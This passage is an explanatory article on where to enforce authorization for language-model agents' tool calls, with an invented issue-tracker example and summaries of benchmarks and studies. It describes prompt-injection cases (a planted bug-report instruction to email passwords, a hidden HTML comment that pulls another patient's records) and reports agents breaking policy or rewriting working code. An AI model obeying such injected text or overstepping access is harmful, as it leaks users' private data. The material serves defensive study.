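# Where to enforce authorization for language-model tool calls

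## How a tool call becomes an action, and where it can be checked

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, look up a customer or send a message on its own. Developers give it those abilities through tools, which are ordinary software such as a database query, a web search or a function that closes a bug report. The model writes a structured request, or tool call, that names a tool and supplies its inputs. A program outside the model then carries out the request. A system that works through a task by making one tool call after another is usually called an agent.

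Once an agent can reach private data and change things in outside systems, something has to decide which of its calls go ahead. This is authorization, the decision about whether a particular party may perform a particular action on a particular thing. Computer security has dealt with authorization for more than fifty years, mostly for programs whose behavior was fixed in advance. But an agent's next action depends on the text the model has just read, some of which strangers may have written. Designers can state the authorization rule in the model's instructions, check it in the code that executes the call, check it at a server through which all calls pass, build it into the credential, or filter what comes back. These places differ in what information is available and what a check there can prevent.

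### An invented example

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A company keeps its bug reports and requests in an issue tracker with forty projects. An engineer who belongs to only one of them, the payments project, asks an agent to summarize that project's open issues. The agent has tools for listing issues, reading an issue, updating an issue and sending email. An administrator set the agent up with a secret token for the tracker, which lets it read all forty projects. One of the open payments issues contains a database password, which a colleague pasted in while reporting a failed login.

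The task requires no updates, no email and nothing from the other thirty-nine projects.

### The path of one call

The harness is the program that runs the model, executes the tool calls it proposes and feeds the results back. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word for all the code that runs between model calls, including code that assembles the prompt, shortens old history and manages memory.

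In the example, the harness first finds out which tools exist. Many systems do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the harness requests a list, and the tool server returns each tool's name, description and input schema. The server may vary the list according to the credential on the request, leaving out tools the caller isn't permitted to use. Leaving out a tool is a mild form of access control, but it doesn't prevent calls to that tool, so the server must still refuse them.

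The harness puts these descriptions into the model's context, which is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output. The context also includes the operator's standing instructions and the engineer's request. A rule in the context, such as "read only the payments project", can change what the model proposes, but it cannot block a call.

The model's first call is to the tool `list_issues`, with the arguments `project: payments` and `state: open`. Nothing has happened in the tracker yet, because the model only proposes the call and other code performs the operation, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The call site is the point in the code where the proposed call becomes a real request, and its location depends on the tool. Anthropic separates client tools, which run in the developer's own application, from server tools such as web search, which run on the provider's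 side. A developer can put a check directly in front of a client tool, but with a server tool depends on whatever controls the provider offers.

The harness can compare the proposed call with the task and refuse it. The tool's own code can also do some of this checking. For example, a wrapper around the email tool could reject every address outside the company, whichever harness sent the call. A larger organization may also run a gateway, a separate server that passes calls from many agents to many tools. MCP now puts the tool's name in a request header and lets a server mark selected arguments for copying into headers, so a gateway can act on them without parsing the body of the request.

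Other facts, such as what the agent did earlier, are harder to obtain at the tool server. In the new version of the Model Context Protocol, each request is sent independently, with no protocol-level session, and can reach any copy of the server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A request to send email therefore arrives without any built-in record that the same agent read a password ten seconds earlier. Servers that need continuity can issue an identifier, called a handle, which the model passes back as an argument in later calls.

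The request reaches the backend, the service that holds the data or performs the action (here, the tracker). The tracker checks the token, finds that it covers payments and thirty-nine other projects, runs the query and returns the issues. The administrator partly decided this outcome weeks ago by choosing the token's permissions. The tracker can also apply its own rules, and it is the last component that can keep a record from leaving storage.

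Before the model receives a tool's result, the tool code, gateway and harness can each remove or mask parts of it. This is called response shaping. Under the MCP specification, servers must sanitize tool outputs, and clients should validate results before passing them to the model.

Finally, the harness adds the result to the context, and the model uses it to write the next call. The model opens the issues one at a time. When it opens the one about the failed login, the password enters the context. This is exposure, which occurs whenever protected data enters a model's context. It can happen without an attacker or a faulty call. Here, the engineer is allowed to read payments issues and asked for a summary of them. After that, the password can appear in anything the model writes, such as the summary, a comment on an issue or an email.

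### What is visible at each place

An enforcement point is a component that stops a call when the policy forbids it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares six positions for an enforcement point, from a guard beside the model to the service that owns the resource. The table below rearranges the comparison to follow the path just described and adds the model's text and the return path. Two of its rows are not strictly enforcement points, because text cannot stop a call and a credential is a limit that another component has to apply.

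| Place | User's identity | Task | Arguments | Individual records | Earlier calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | Only if someone writes it there | Yes | Yes, as the model composes them | Only after they arrive | Those still in the context |
| Harness | Yes, if the application passes on the login | Yes | Yes | Only after they arrive | Yes, if it keeps the history |
| Tool code | Only if the harness forwards it | Only if the harness forwards it | Yes | Usually only in the response | Only with its own log |
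| Gateway | If the token names the user | Usually not | Yes | Only in responses that pass through | Those that passed through, if it keeps a log |
| Credential | Fixed at issue; may name only the agent | Rarely; permissions are usually broader than one task | No, beyond the limits set at issue | No, beyond the limits set at issue | No |
| Backend | Often only the holder of the credential | Usually not | Yes | Yes, before release | Only requests made to itself |
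| Return path | Depends on the component doing the filtering | Depends on the component | Yes, if matched to the request | Yes, after the backend has released them | Depends on the component |

Surapani and colleagues find that checks closer to the resource can be enforced more firmly than checks closer to the model, but have less information about the task the call serves. In the example, the harness has the engineer's request and could flag a call for the payroll project as unrelated. The tracker has only a valid token and a well-formed query. But the harness can act only on calls that go through it. If a second program held the same token, its requests would bypass the harness and still reach the tracker.

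The last column matters because a series of permitted calls can add up to a leak. An agent may be allowed to read an issue and perhaps to send email, but reading the password and then emailing it to a stranger is a leak. A check that evaluates each call separately has no basis for blocking either step. Surapani and colleagues argue that enforcement must consider the agent's path as well as each individual call. They rank limiting what an agent can piece together from several permitted reads among the least solved problems in the field.

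They also include the sandbox, which the table leaves out and which is an operating-system boundary around the agent's processes. A sandbox can stop a command that deletes the disk, but it cannot distinguish a wanted email from an unwanted one because both look like the same permitted network connection.

### Identity, permission and the two old principles

Much of the vocabulary here dates back to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting a principal access to certain information. Its glossary defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations and is therefore the unit of accountability.

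An agent can easily be authenticated without its request being authorized. When the tracker accepts the token, it confirms the agent's identity, but not whether this engineer may have the requested records for this task. The call involves several principals: the engineer, the company that deployed the agent, the agent itself and any further agents to which it hands work. If the token names only the agent, the tracker cannot distinguish a request made for the engineer from one made for the finance director.

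Saltzer and Schroeder also listed eight design principles, two of which apply to everything that follows. Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". It covers startup, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and it requires a reliable way to identify the source of every request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also suspicious of any system that remembers the result of an earlier check to save time. For agents, this principle counts against approving a tool once at the start of a session and letting every later call through. It also counts against any route around the check. Suppose the invented agent could also run shell commands, and the tracker token sat in a file those commands could read. The agent could then query the tracker directly, bypassing even a careful check on `list_issues`.

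Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder saw its main use as limiting the damage from an accident or error. Surapani and colleagues apply it at several levels in an agent: which tools the model is shown, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments it may use, how much of a response comes back, and how much authority passes to a sub-agent. The invented agent falls short on most of these, though it could do its job with two read-only tools and access to one project.

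A system can satisfy complete mediation or least privilege without satisfying the other. If the tracker checks every request against a token that grants access to forty projects, mediation is complete, but the token still grants far too much privilege.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a short article by Hardy from October 1988, describes a different kind of failure. It tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there was kept in a directory called SYSX, and users could name a file for its debugging output. The company also wanted the compiler to record usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so it gave the compiler permission to write in that directory. The billing records were in SYSX too. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the debugging file. The operating system checked that the compiler had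 permission to write there and let it proceed, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy asks who was to blame, which is hard to answer because the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the company gave the compiler a new permission for another purpose. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license on its home directory, and it had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. A program is a confused deputy when it has legitimate authority and someone who lacks that authority gets it to act for them.

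Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object it names. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Under MCP's guidance, a handle on a server that authenticates its callers is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authorization against it on every call. A server that skips this check can let callers use objects they have no right to, as Hardy's compiler did.

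The hypothetical agent is the same kind of deputy. The engineer has no access to the payroll project, but the agent's token does. She can therefore read payroll issues without hacking anything, just by asking an honest question about them. The agent requests the issues with its token, the tracker accepts the token because it is valid, and the engineer sees records she isn't authorized to read.

### Prompt injection

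An outsider can exploit the same weakness through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text the model reads so that it acts on them as if they came from its user. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish a direct form, in which the user's own input overrides the operator's instructions, from an indirect form, in which the instructions sit in third-party data that the model retrieves. Surapani and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues (2023) with showing that an attacker can use the indirect form without interacting with the application, by controlling a web page, email or document that the model will later process.

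The cause is how the context is built. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how software joins the system's instructions, the user's request and the output of tools into one continuous sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, but the model's architecture does not separate the parts. The model processes a sentence in a bug report through the same mechanisms as a sentence from the engineer.

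Suppose customers can file issues in the payments project, and one files a plausible bug report with a line telling any assistant that reads it to email the contents of all login-related issues to an outside address. The agent reads the report because its task is to summarize it. If it follows the instruction, it sends the password out through a tool it is authorized to use. Surapani and colleagues treat injection as a way around authorization, a confused deputy problem in which the misleading request arrives as data. They argue that the severity depends on how much authority the agent has at that moment, much more than on how cleverly the injection is worded. An agent without an email tool could still be fooled by the same line, but it could not send the email.

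### AgentDojo and the attack success rate

Several results in later sections come from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues built to measure this kind of attack. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each has working tools and a stored state that calls can change. AgentDojo includes 97 ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 injection tasks, which are attackers' goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

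Each setting pairs every user task with every injection task. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which gives 240 pairs. Slack adds 105, travel 140 and banking 144, for a total of 629 security cases. In each case, the user gives the agent an ordinary task, while the attacker's text sits somewhere an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email. Each user task comes with a list of the calls needed to solve it, which helps the testers put the injection where the agent will read it.

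For each task, a function written in ordinary code decides the outcome by inspecting the state of the simulated system, for example to see whether the money moved. The designers avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without adversarial side effects. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Judging a defense requires at least benign utility and the attack success rate, because an agent that refused every call would have an attack success rate of zero.

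The rate depends on the attacks the testers chose, and a defense that stops a fixed set of injections may fail against one written with that defense in mind. AgentDojo's designers made it extensible for this reason. Two published rates may also rest on different sets of cases, because the test has grown. One extension, *agentdojo inspect*, added injection tasks about mass data theft, and Hofer and colleagues put the number of pairings at more than 900, compared with the original 629. AgentDojo remains in regular use; *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models in all four settings.

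AgentDojo's more important limit for deciding where to put a check is that it counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's goal was met. If the invented agent read the password and a check then blocked the email, an injection task that asked for that email would count as a failed attack, even though the password would still be in the model's context.

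## Rules given to the model as text

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to tell it what it may do. In the invented example, the administrator could write "read only the payments project" in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. The email tool's description could include a rule to use it only for addresses inside the company, and a guide to the tracker's API could include a warning against exporting whole projects. Developers who use coding agents put similar rules in a project file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of every session.

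Rules given to the model as text are documentation, and they work by changing which tool calls the model proposes. A rule can fail because the model doesn't follow it, because the model lacks the facts needed to apply it, or because hostile text overrides it. Better wording may help with the first problem but does little for the second, and how much it helps with the third depends on what the attacker writes.

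### How a written rule reaches the model

A rule's position in the context has a large effect on how much weight the model gives it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how two coding agents deliver project files. Anthropic's Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md into a user message directly after the system prompt, with a preamble that tells the model to follow these instructions over its default behavior. OpenAI's Codex CLI also places AGENTS.md in a user message, inside a tag that marks it as instructions. The project's code arrives later, as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank system and user messages above tool output, so that a sentence hidden in a web page cannot redirect the model. Because the instruction file arrives in a user message, the same training leads the model to give high rank to whatever the file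 contains.

Xu and Wu tested how strong this effect is with 40 small Python projects. In each, an outdated instruction file specified one convention while the existing code used another, for example `print` instead of logging. Claude Code and Codex CLI then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of 720 choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20. When Xu and Wu ran every project with one extra sentence in the user's own instruction file, saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

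A written rule can therefore change an agent's behavior a lot, but in this experiment it did so because it was an instruction, whether or not it was still correct. Access rules go out of date as easily as coding conventions. If AGENTS.md still lists a contractor as an approved recipient a month after the contract ended, an agent may well keep sending that person files.

Rules given as text also leave the tool itself unchanged. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Markdownify, an MCP server with a tool that converts web pages to Markdown. Before a patch, its code checked only that the web address was not empty, so someone who persuaded a model to supply an address on the server's private network could make the tool fetch a page that outsiders should not reach. A warning in the tool's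 description might have stopped the model from sending such an address, but if the model sent it anyway, the server would still have fetched the page.

Most tool descriptions don't include even a warning. Shi and colleagues collected 1,856 tool descriptions from 100 MCP server projects on GitHub. About 65% stated only the tool's basic function, and only 7.00% included any security restriction, guidance against misuse or access boundary. Descriptions of individual parameters more often gave constraints, such as a required format, but only 1.83% mentioned security.

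### Rules the model does not follow

Two studies from 2026 measured how often coding agents follow their project files. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four wordings of one rule, which required the agent to put the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every Python function it added or changed. They appended the rule as the last line of the instruction file in 86 programming tasks, worded as a direct instruction, an instruction with a reason, a condition ("if you add or modify...") or a prohibition ("never add or modify... without"). Each version ran three times per task with four pairings of harness and model. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent added or changed carried the comment.

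| Harness and model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Compliance with the same line in the same position ranged from 0% to 78.0%. Wherever wording made a significant difference, agents followed the conditional version less often than the direct version or the one with a reason. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that agents overlook a condition more easily because they must first judge whether their own action meets it. This is awkward for access control, where many rules are conditions or prohibitions. They tested only one sentence per style, so the differences may come from those sentences rather than the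 styles. The 86 tasks also came from only ten repositories.

Tsuchida and colleagues changed the model and the harness together, so the cause of the large gap between the two harnesses is unclear. Whatever the cause, a team sharing one AGENTS.md cannot assume that a rule that works with one member's agent will work with another's.

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) examined real projects instead. They matched 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that coding agents had made in 268 repositories. One language model extracted the individual instructions, and a second wrote small programs to check whether commits obeyed them. This left 2,053 instructions that had a working check and applied to at least one commit.

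On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but they followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% never. A developer who spot-checks a few rules and finds that agents obey them therefore learns little about the other rules.

The individual rates are rough because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and 540 had only one, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. The split remained when Voria and colleagues kept only instructions with at least five commits. The quality of the checks is a larger problem, since a manual review of 94 found that only 67 correctly measured what the instruction asked for. The study also didn't compare these results with the same agents working without the instruction, so the agents may have done some of what was asked anyway.

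An agent may also fail to follow a rule because it never read the rule. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, built a benchmark called SWE-CC by turning the contributor guides of 12 open-source projects into 823 rules that a program can check. They ran four models in two harnesses on 500 tasks, each of which required a complete contribution with commits, tests and a description. The checks covered both the finished work and the steps the agent took.

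When the agents received only the locations of the guides and an instruction to consult them first, they followed between 51.8% and 63.8% of the applicable rules. They tried to open a guide in only 28.9% of runs and retrieved rule text in 12.6%. Dang and colleagues then put all the rules in one local file. Agents opened it in 91.6% of runs, but compliance rose only to between 56.9% and 71.2%. Poor retrieval therefore accounted for only a modest part of the noncompliance, since agents with the rules in their context still broke around a third of those that applied.

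Hardly any of this evidence concerns security. The rule about `# @tracked` is a bookkeeping convention. The eight categories in SWE-CC cover matters such as documentation, code style, tests and commit messages, but not security. Voria and colleagues had a security category, but only 18 of its instructions reached the final analysis, with a mean compliance of 58.6%. Their method also could not have detected a forbidden read, because it inspects the files an agent leaves behind, and reading a payroll record leaves nothing in a commit. Models may follow "never open payroll issues" more reliably than a rule about comments. These three studies don't establish whether they do, but they show that having a rule in the right file is poor evidence that a model will follow it.

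*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) comes closer to authorization, because its policies govern tool calls. Without the policy in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 executed violating calls in over 98% of the test episodes designed to provoke them. With the policy, the rate was far lower than the coding studies would suggest, but still 14.77% on one test set and 13.16% on the other.

### Rules the model lacks the facts to apply

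A model that tries to obey every rule can still break one if it lacks the facts on which the rule depends. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The agent shares the folder's handbook, setup guide and "Team Reference Sheet". But the sheet is a staff-planning document that only managers and the personnel department may see, and the department had put it in the folder temporarily. The user meant well, the tool worked, and nothing in the file listing showed that the sheet was restricted.

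Wu and Gong built PhantomPolicy, a benchmark of such cases that simulates a company with 30 contacts and 40 documents. It has 60 risky cases, in which the requested action breaks a policy, and 60 safe cases, in which a similar action is allowed. The risky cases fall into eight categories. In some, the agent sends a file to a person whose engagement has ended; in others, it reads an internal report and later includes it in a summary for an outside partner. Several people share a name, including three called John Chen, one of whom is an outside lawyer who is no longer active. Tool responses contain ordinary business data without contact status or labels such as "confidential".

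The five models tested were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5 mini from OpenAI. Human reviewers read all 600 transcripts. The models committed violations in 286 of the 300 risky runs, or 95.3%. The rate would probably be lower in a more careful setup, because the system prompt told the models to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions. Wu and Gong chose this prompt to resemble common deployments and acknowledge that it likely raised the rate.

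They then added the company's general rules to the system prompt but still withheld the facts about particular people and documents. Violations fell to 122 of 300 risky cases (40.7%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke policy in 15 of its 60 cases, GPT-5.4 nano in 51, and the other three models in 18 or 19 each.

Rules helped even when the facts were missing, probably because they made the models more cautious. A model told that some documents are restricted may decline or hedge when a request looks sensitive, even if it cannot tell whether the requested document is one of them. Wu and Gong's main results include violations in the safe cases, which stayed at about 6%, but not legitimate requests that the models refused. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models refusing more requests overall.

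Wu and Gong gave the missing facts to a separate checker, called Sentinel, to test whether their absence was the obstacle. Sentinel holds a graph of the company's contacts, documents, projects and groups, including each document's audience and each contact's status. When the agent reads a document, Sentinel adds it to a list of sources for that session. When the agent proposes an email, Sentinel makes a temporary copy of the graph, adds a link from every source on the list to the recipient, and tests the result against seven rules. For example, an agent that has read a partner overview and an internal quarterly report might try to email a combined summary to a partner's employee. Sentinel allows the link from the overview but blocks the email because the link from the report connects an internal document to an outside person.

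For comparison, Wu and Gong ran a simple content inspector that searched visible text for patterns such as sums of money and words like "salary" or "pricing". Sentinel classified 93.0% of the transcripts correctly, compared with 68.8% for the inspector. The inspector was rarely wrong when it blocked something, but it caught only about 40% of the violations. It can miss an email to a lawyer whose engagement has expired, for example, because the email may contain no suspicious words. Wu and Gong did not intend the inspector to represent commercial products, which also use metadata and trained classifiers.

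Sentinel achieved its score under favorable conditions. The same team built the cases and the checker, and the graph contained every relevant fact. Sentinel still missed 37 violations, though in ten of these it asked for clarification, which the scoring did not count as a block. When Wu and Gong deleted entries from the graph at random, the share of violations Sentinel caught fell almost proportionally. In that test, it caught 100% with a complete graph, an average of 86.8% with 90% of the entries, and 51.6% with half. A company that wanted such a checker would need to keep accurate, current records of who may see what, as it would for any enforcement point.

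Sentinel also never blocks a read. It checks whether information may leave, and by then the restricted document is in the model's context. Sentinel examines only tool calls, so it would not detect the document's contents if the model put them in its reply to the user instead of an email.

### Annotations as a source of facts

One partial remedy is to attach facts to the tools themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has supported this since March 2025 through tool annotations, which are mainly for the client, the part of the harness that talks to tool servers. The MCP project's blog describes four annotations, each either true or false.

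| Annotation | What it states | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with external entities | True |

By default, a client should treat a tool without annotations as one that changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and may bring in outside content. In the invented example, the tracker's server could mark `list_issues` as read-only, and the harness could then run it without asking the engineer. However, many servers supply no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

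The word "hint" is deliberate, because under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, descriptions of tool behavior "should be considered untrusted, unless obtained from a trusted server". A server can label a tool read-only and still delete files when the harness calls it, and the protocol cannot compare the label with the code. During the original design discussion, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The eventual compromise let each client decide how much weight to give a hint.

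A company that runs its own servers has reason to trust their annotations, and its harness can use them as input to an actual check. For example, the harness itself might enforce a rule that blocks tools that reach the outside world once a session has read private data. The project's blog similarly separates hints from contracts, saying that a safety property that depends on an annotation being true belongs in the authorization layer or the runtime.

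Even truthful annotations would not have solved the onboarding case, because they describe a tool and the missing facts were about one document and one recipient. Annotations also describe each tool separately, but the danger often comes from a combination of tools. The programmer Simon Willison calls one such combination the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A tool that searches email may be harmless in one session and help an attacker steal data in another, depending on which other tools are available. Nearly a year after annotations appeared, developers had five open proposals for new ones, covering things such as secrets, sensitivity and unsafe output.

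### Text that overrides the rule

An attacker can supply instructions that contradict a rule instead of waiting for the model to overlook it. If the system prompt forbids sending issue contents outside the company but a customer's bug report tells the agent to send them, the outcome depends on which text influences the model more.

Training models to rank instructions above tool output is meant to make them follow the operator's rules when tool output contradicts those rules. It helps, but the ranking is a learned tendency and can fail. The MCP project's blog cites a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar entry, an MCP server for the calendar and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. If an agent has unrestricted access to a command line, an attacker can get data out once the agent follows a single injected instruction.

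Hostile text is more dangerous when the model receives it as an instruction. Someone who can change AGENTS.md can add a line that the harness will deliver in the same message as the team's own rules. A tool server can do something similar through its tool descriptions, which the model reads when it chooses a tool. Xu and Wu's results give some reason for concern, because Claude Code usually followed the instruction file even after noticing that it conflicted with the code. Their files asked only for harmless coding conventions, though, so an agent might refuse an instruction to send out passwords.

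A firmer warning in the system prompt only adds text to the model's context. It may lower the attack success rate considerably, but it cannot guarantee that an attack will fail, because the model can still propose an unauthorized email and the email tool will send whatever it receives.

### The case for text: SPELLSMITH

The most favorable results for text rules come from Shi and colleagues, who argue that such rules can protect faulty tools that won't be repaired soon. They collected 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. Of these vulnerabilities, 43 were taint-style, meaning that the software passed untrusted input to a sensitive operation such as a system command, database query or network request. Only six were cases of unauthorized access.

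Repairs were slow and often large, taking 37.3 days on average and changing about 204 lines of code in three or four files. Unfixed vulnerabilities had been public for 92.3 days on average. Four of 41 repaired tools remained exploitable. Markdownify's patch, for instance, added a filter for private network addresses, but a user soon pointed out that the filter inherited the weaknesses of the library it relied on. Many users also cannot change a tool's code or don't want to maintain their own version.

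SPELLSMITH, the method Shi and colleagues propose, does not change the server. It first reads a tool's name, description and inputs to estimate which risky operation the tool can perform and which inputs an attacker might control. It then rewrites the description to include that risk and the kinds of request the model should refuse. Finally, it adds a reflection step in which the model reconsiders the user's intent, the chosen tool and the arguments before sending each call, and can refuse or revise the call.

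The test used 792 malicious prompts against 130 tools, and many of the prompts were disguised with known methods for getting around a model's refusals. The model was GPT-4o, which was already old by 2026. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Text added to the tool description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.89% | 3.16% |
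| General warning about this type of vulnerability | 28.41% | 1.52% |
| Specific warning about the wrong vulnerability | 12.75% | 0.51% |
| Specific warning about the identified vulnerability | 9.09% | 0.13% |

The full method reduced attack success to 0.13%, or one case in 792. Rewriting the descriptions alone reduced it from about 64% to 9%, while reflection with unchanged descriptions reduced it to 3.16%. With reflection, the results for correct and wrong warnings differed by three cases.

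The result for wrong warnings suggests that the model was not using the security information very precisely. Any specific warning seems to have made it more suspicious, which is useful only if it still performs ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues report no test on harmless requests, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the improvement came from better judgment and how much from refusing more.

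The paper's introduction mentions an evaluation against adversarial attacks, but the experiments cover only overall effectiveness and the contribution of each component. The disguises used in the attacks came from earlier work on jailbreaking, meaning prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and no attacks were written specifically to get around SPELLSMITH's warnings and reflection step. A determined attacker would read the tool descriptions, which are often public, and look for wording that satisfies the reflection step.

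SPELLSMITH also assumes that the tool's provider, the server and the connection are trustworthy, and that attacks arrive in the user's input. It therefore doesn't cover most of the danger in the invented example, where the hostile line is in a bug report that the agent has fetched. During reflection, the model judges whether the user appears authorized, but only from the text in its context, which doesn't include the company's login records unless someone supplies them.

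The reflection step also relies on a program that runs it before every call and blocks the call if the answer is no. This makes it similar to a check in the harness, except that the model that proposed the call also decides whether to block it. If hostile text misled the model when it proposed the call, that text is still in its context when it reflects and could mislead it again.

Slow patching is a valid reason to use text in the meantime, since rewriting a description takes minutes and needs no access to the server's code. It is a weaker reason to use text instead of repairing the code. In 37 of the 41 repaired tools, the fix removed the vulnerability for every caller, including ordinary programs that never read a description. Shi and colleagues also did not test their claim about how effective text is compared with code, since none of their test conditions used a patched server.

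### What text and training leave for other checks

Researchers more often hold that instructions and training reduce the work left for external checks, and few claim that text alone is enough. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, argues that training makes bad sequences of actions less likely in advance but does not check any particular sequence, and that alignment "reduces but cannot eliminate the need for external validation". Surapani and colleagues also conclude that aligned models still need explicit authorization controls.

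Adding the policy to the prompt cut violations by more than half in PhantomPolicy and by about 85% in *AgentPolicyForge*. SPELLSMITH's rewritten descriptions did about as well as the prompt in *AgentPolicyForge*. These figures come from tests full of situations designed to provoke a violation, so they are weak evidence of how often violations occur in normal use.

The evidence for training is more mixed. In SWE-CC, agents followed about 84% of the rules on language and framework style whether or not they were given the rules, which Dang and colleagues attribute to habits formed in training. But training can supply only habits that many projects share. Just 12 of the 823 rules resembled a rule in another project, and some contradicted each other. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask forbids one. Access rules are at least as project-specific, and general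 training could not teach a model that a particular engineer belongs to the payments project and left another team last week.

Developers can also train a model on the policies it will face. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) trains the agent itself, with rewards based on whether its actions verifiably comply. *AgentPolicyForge* trained a separate guard model to review proposed calls. With this guard, the violation rates on the two test sets were 8.22% and 7.89%, compared with 14.77% and 13.16% when Claude Sonnet 5 policed itself. Three models used as guards without this training had rates between 10.47% and 16.64%.

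Putting the policy in the prompt reduces how many violations the external check must block, but not how many calls it must examine. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls a month, 100 of them in situations like those in *AgentPolicyForge*. By that paper's figures, adding the policy would reduce violations from about 98 to about 15. The check must still examine all 10,000 calls, because nobody knows in advance which 15 will be violations. But it will refuse fewer calls, so it will interrupt fewer tasks and raise fewer alarms. If the check has a gap, fewer bad calls will get through. These benefits make the policy worth including, since it requires little more than a paragraph of text.

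A rule that fails one time in seven, or even one in twelve, offers little protection against an attacker who can keep filing bug reports until one works.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls reliance on prompts "Pretty Please" enforcement and recommends against it wherever a hard mechanism is available. It allows softer methods for policies too vague to state exactly, such as a rule against flattering the user. The invented company has rules of both types. Software can look up which project the engineer belongs to, so code should enforce the project restriction even if the prompt also mentions it. Deciding whether a summary includes more detail about a customer than the reader needs takes judgment, so an instruction to the model is probably the best the company can do.

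## Checks in the code that executes the call

A check at the call site is ordinary code, so hostile text that has misled the model cannot change the check's result unless the check relies on something the model wrote.

### A tool that accepts any patient number

The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant, FailMed AI, to demonstrate the problem. Patients log in to a web page and ask a model, Claude 3 Haiku, about their records. The model has a tool called `get_patient_medical_history`, which takes a `patient_id` and returns whatever the database holds for that ID. The test user, John Doe, is patient 1. When he asked for another patient's history, the model passed that patient's ID to the tool, which returned the records.

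Quarkslab then added a line to the system prompt limiting the assistant to the records of the logged-in patient, and the same request failed. Next, Quarkslab gave the assistant an HTML page about a diabetes study, with a hidden comment that the study required the full history of patient 2. This time the model made the call, and the tool again returned the records.

The repaired tool reads the user's number from the login session, compares it with the `patient_id` in the call and refuses the call if they differ. A shorter version has no `patient_id` parameter and always fetches the records of whoever is logged in. With the tool repaired, the attack failed even under the original system prompt, which contained no access rule.

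Removing the parameter is the better repair when the tool can work without it, because the model then has nothing to fill in wrongly. A doctor with many patients would need a tool that keeps the parameter and has a rule about which patients are hers. The demonstration used one model from 2024 and a handful of prompts, so it doesn't show how often such attacks work, but the repaired tool refuses the call regardless of how often they do.

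### The check, step by step

The same approach works for the invented issue tracker. Suppose the agent proposes `read_issue(issue_id: 4172)` for the engineer who belongs only to the payments project. The following code handles the call:

```
handle(call, session):
    try:
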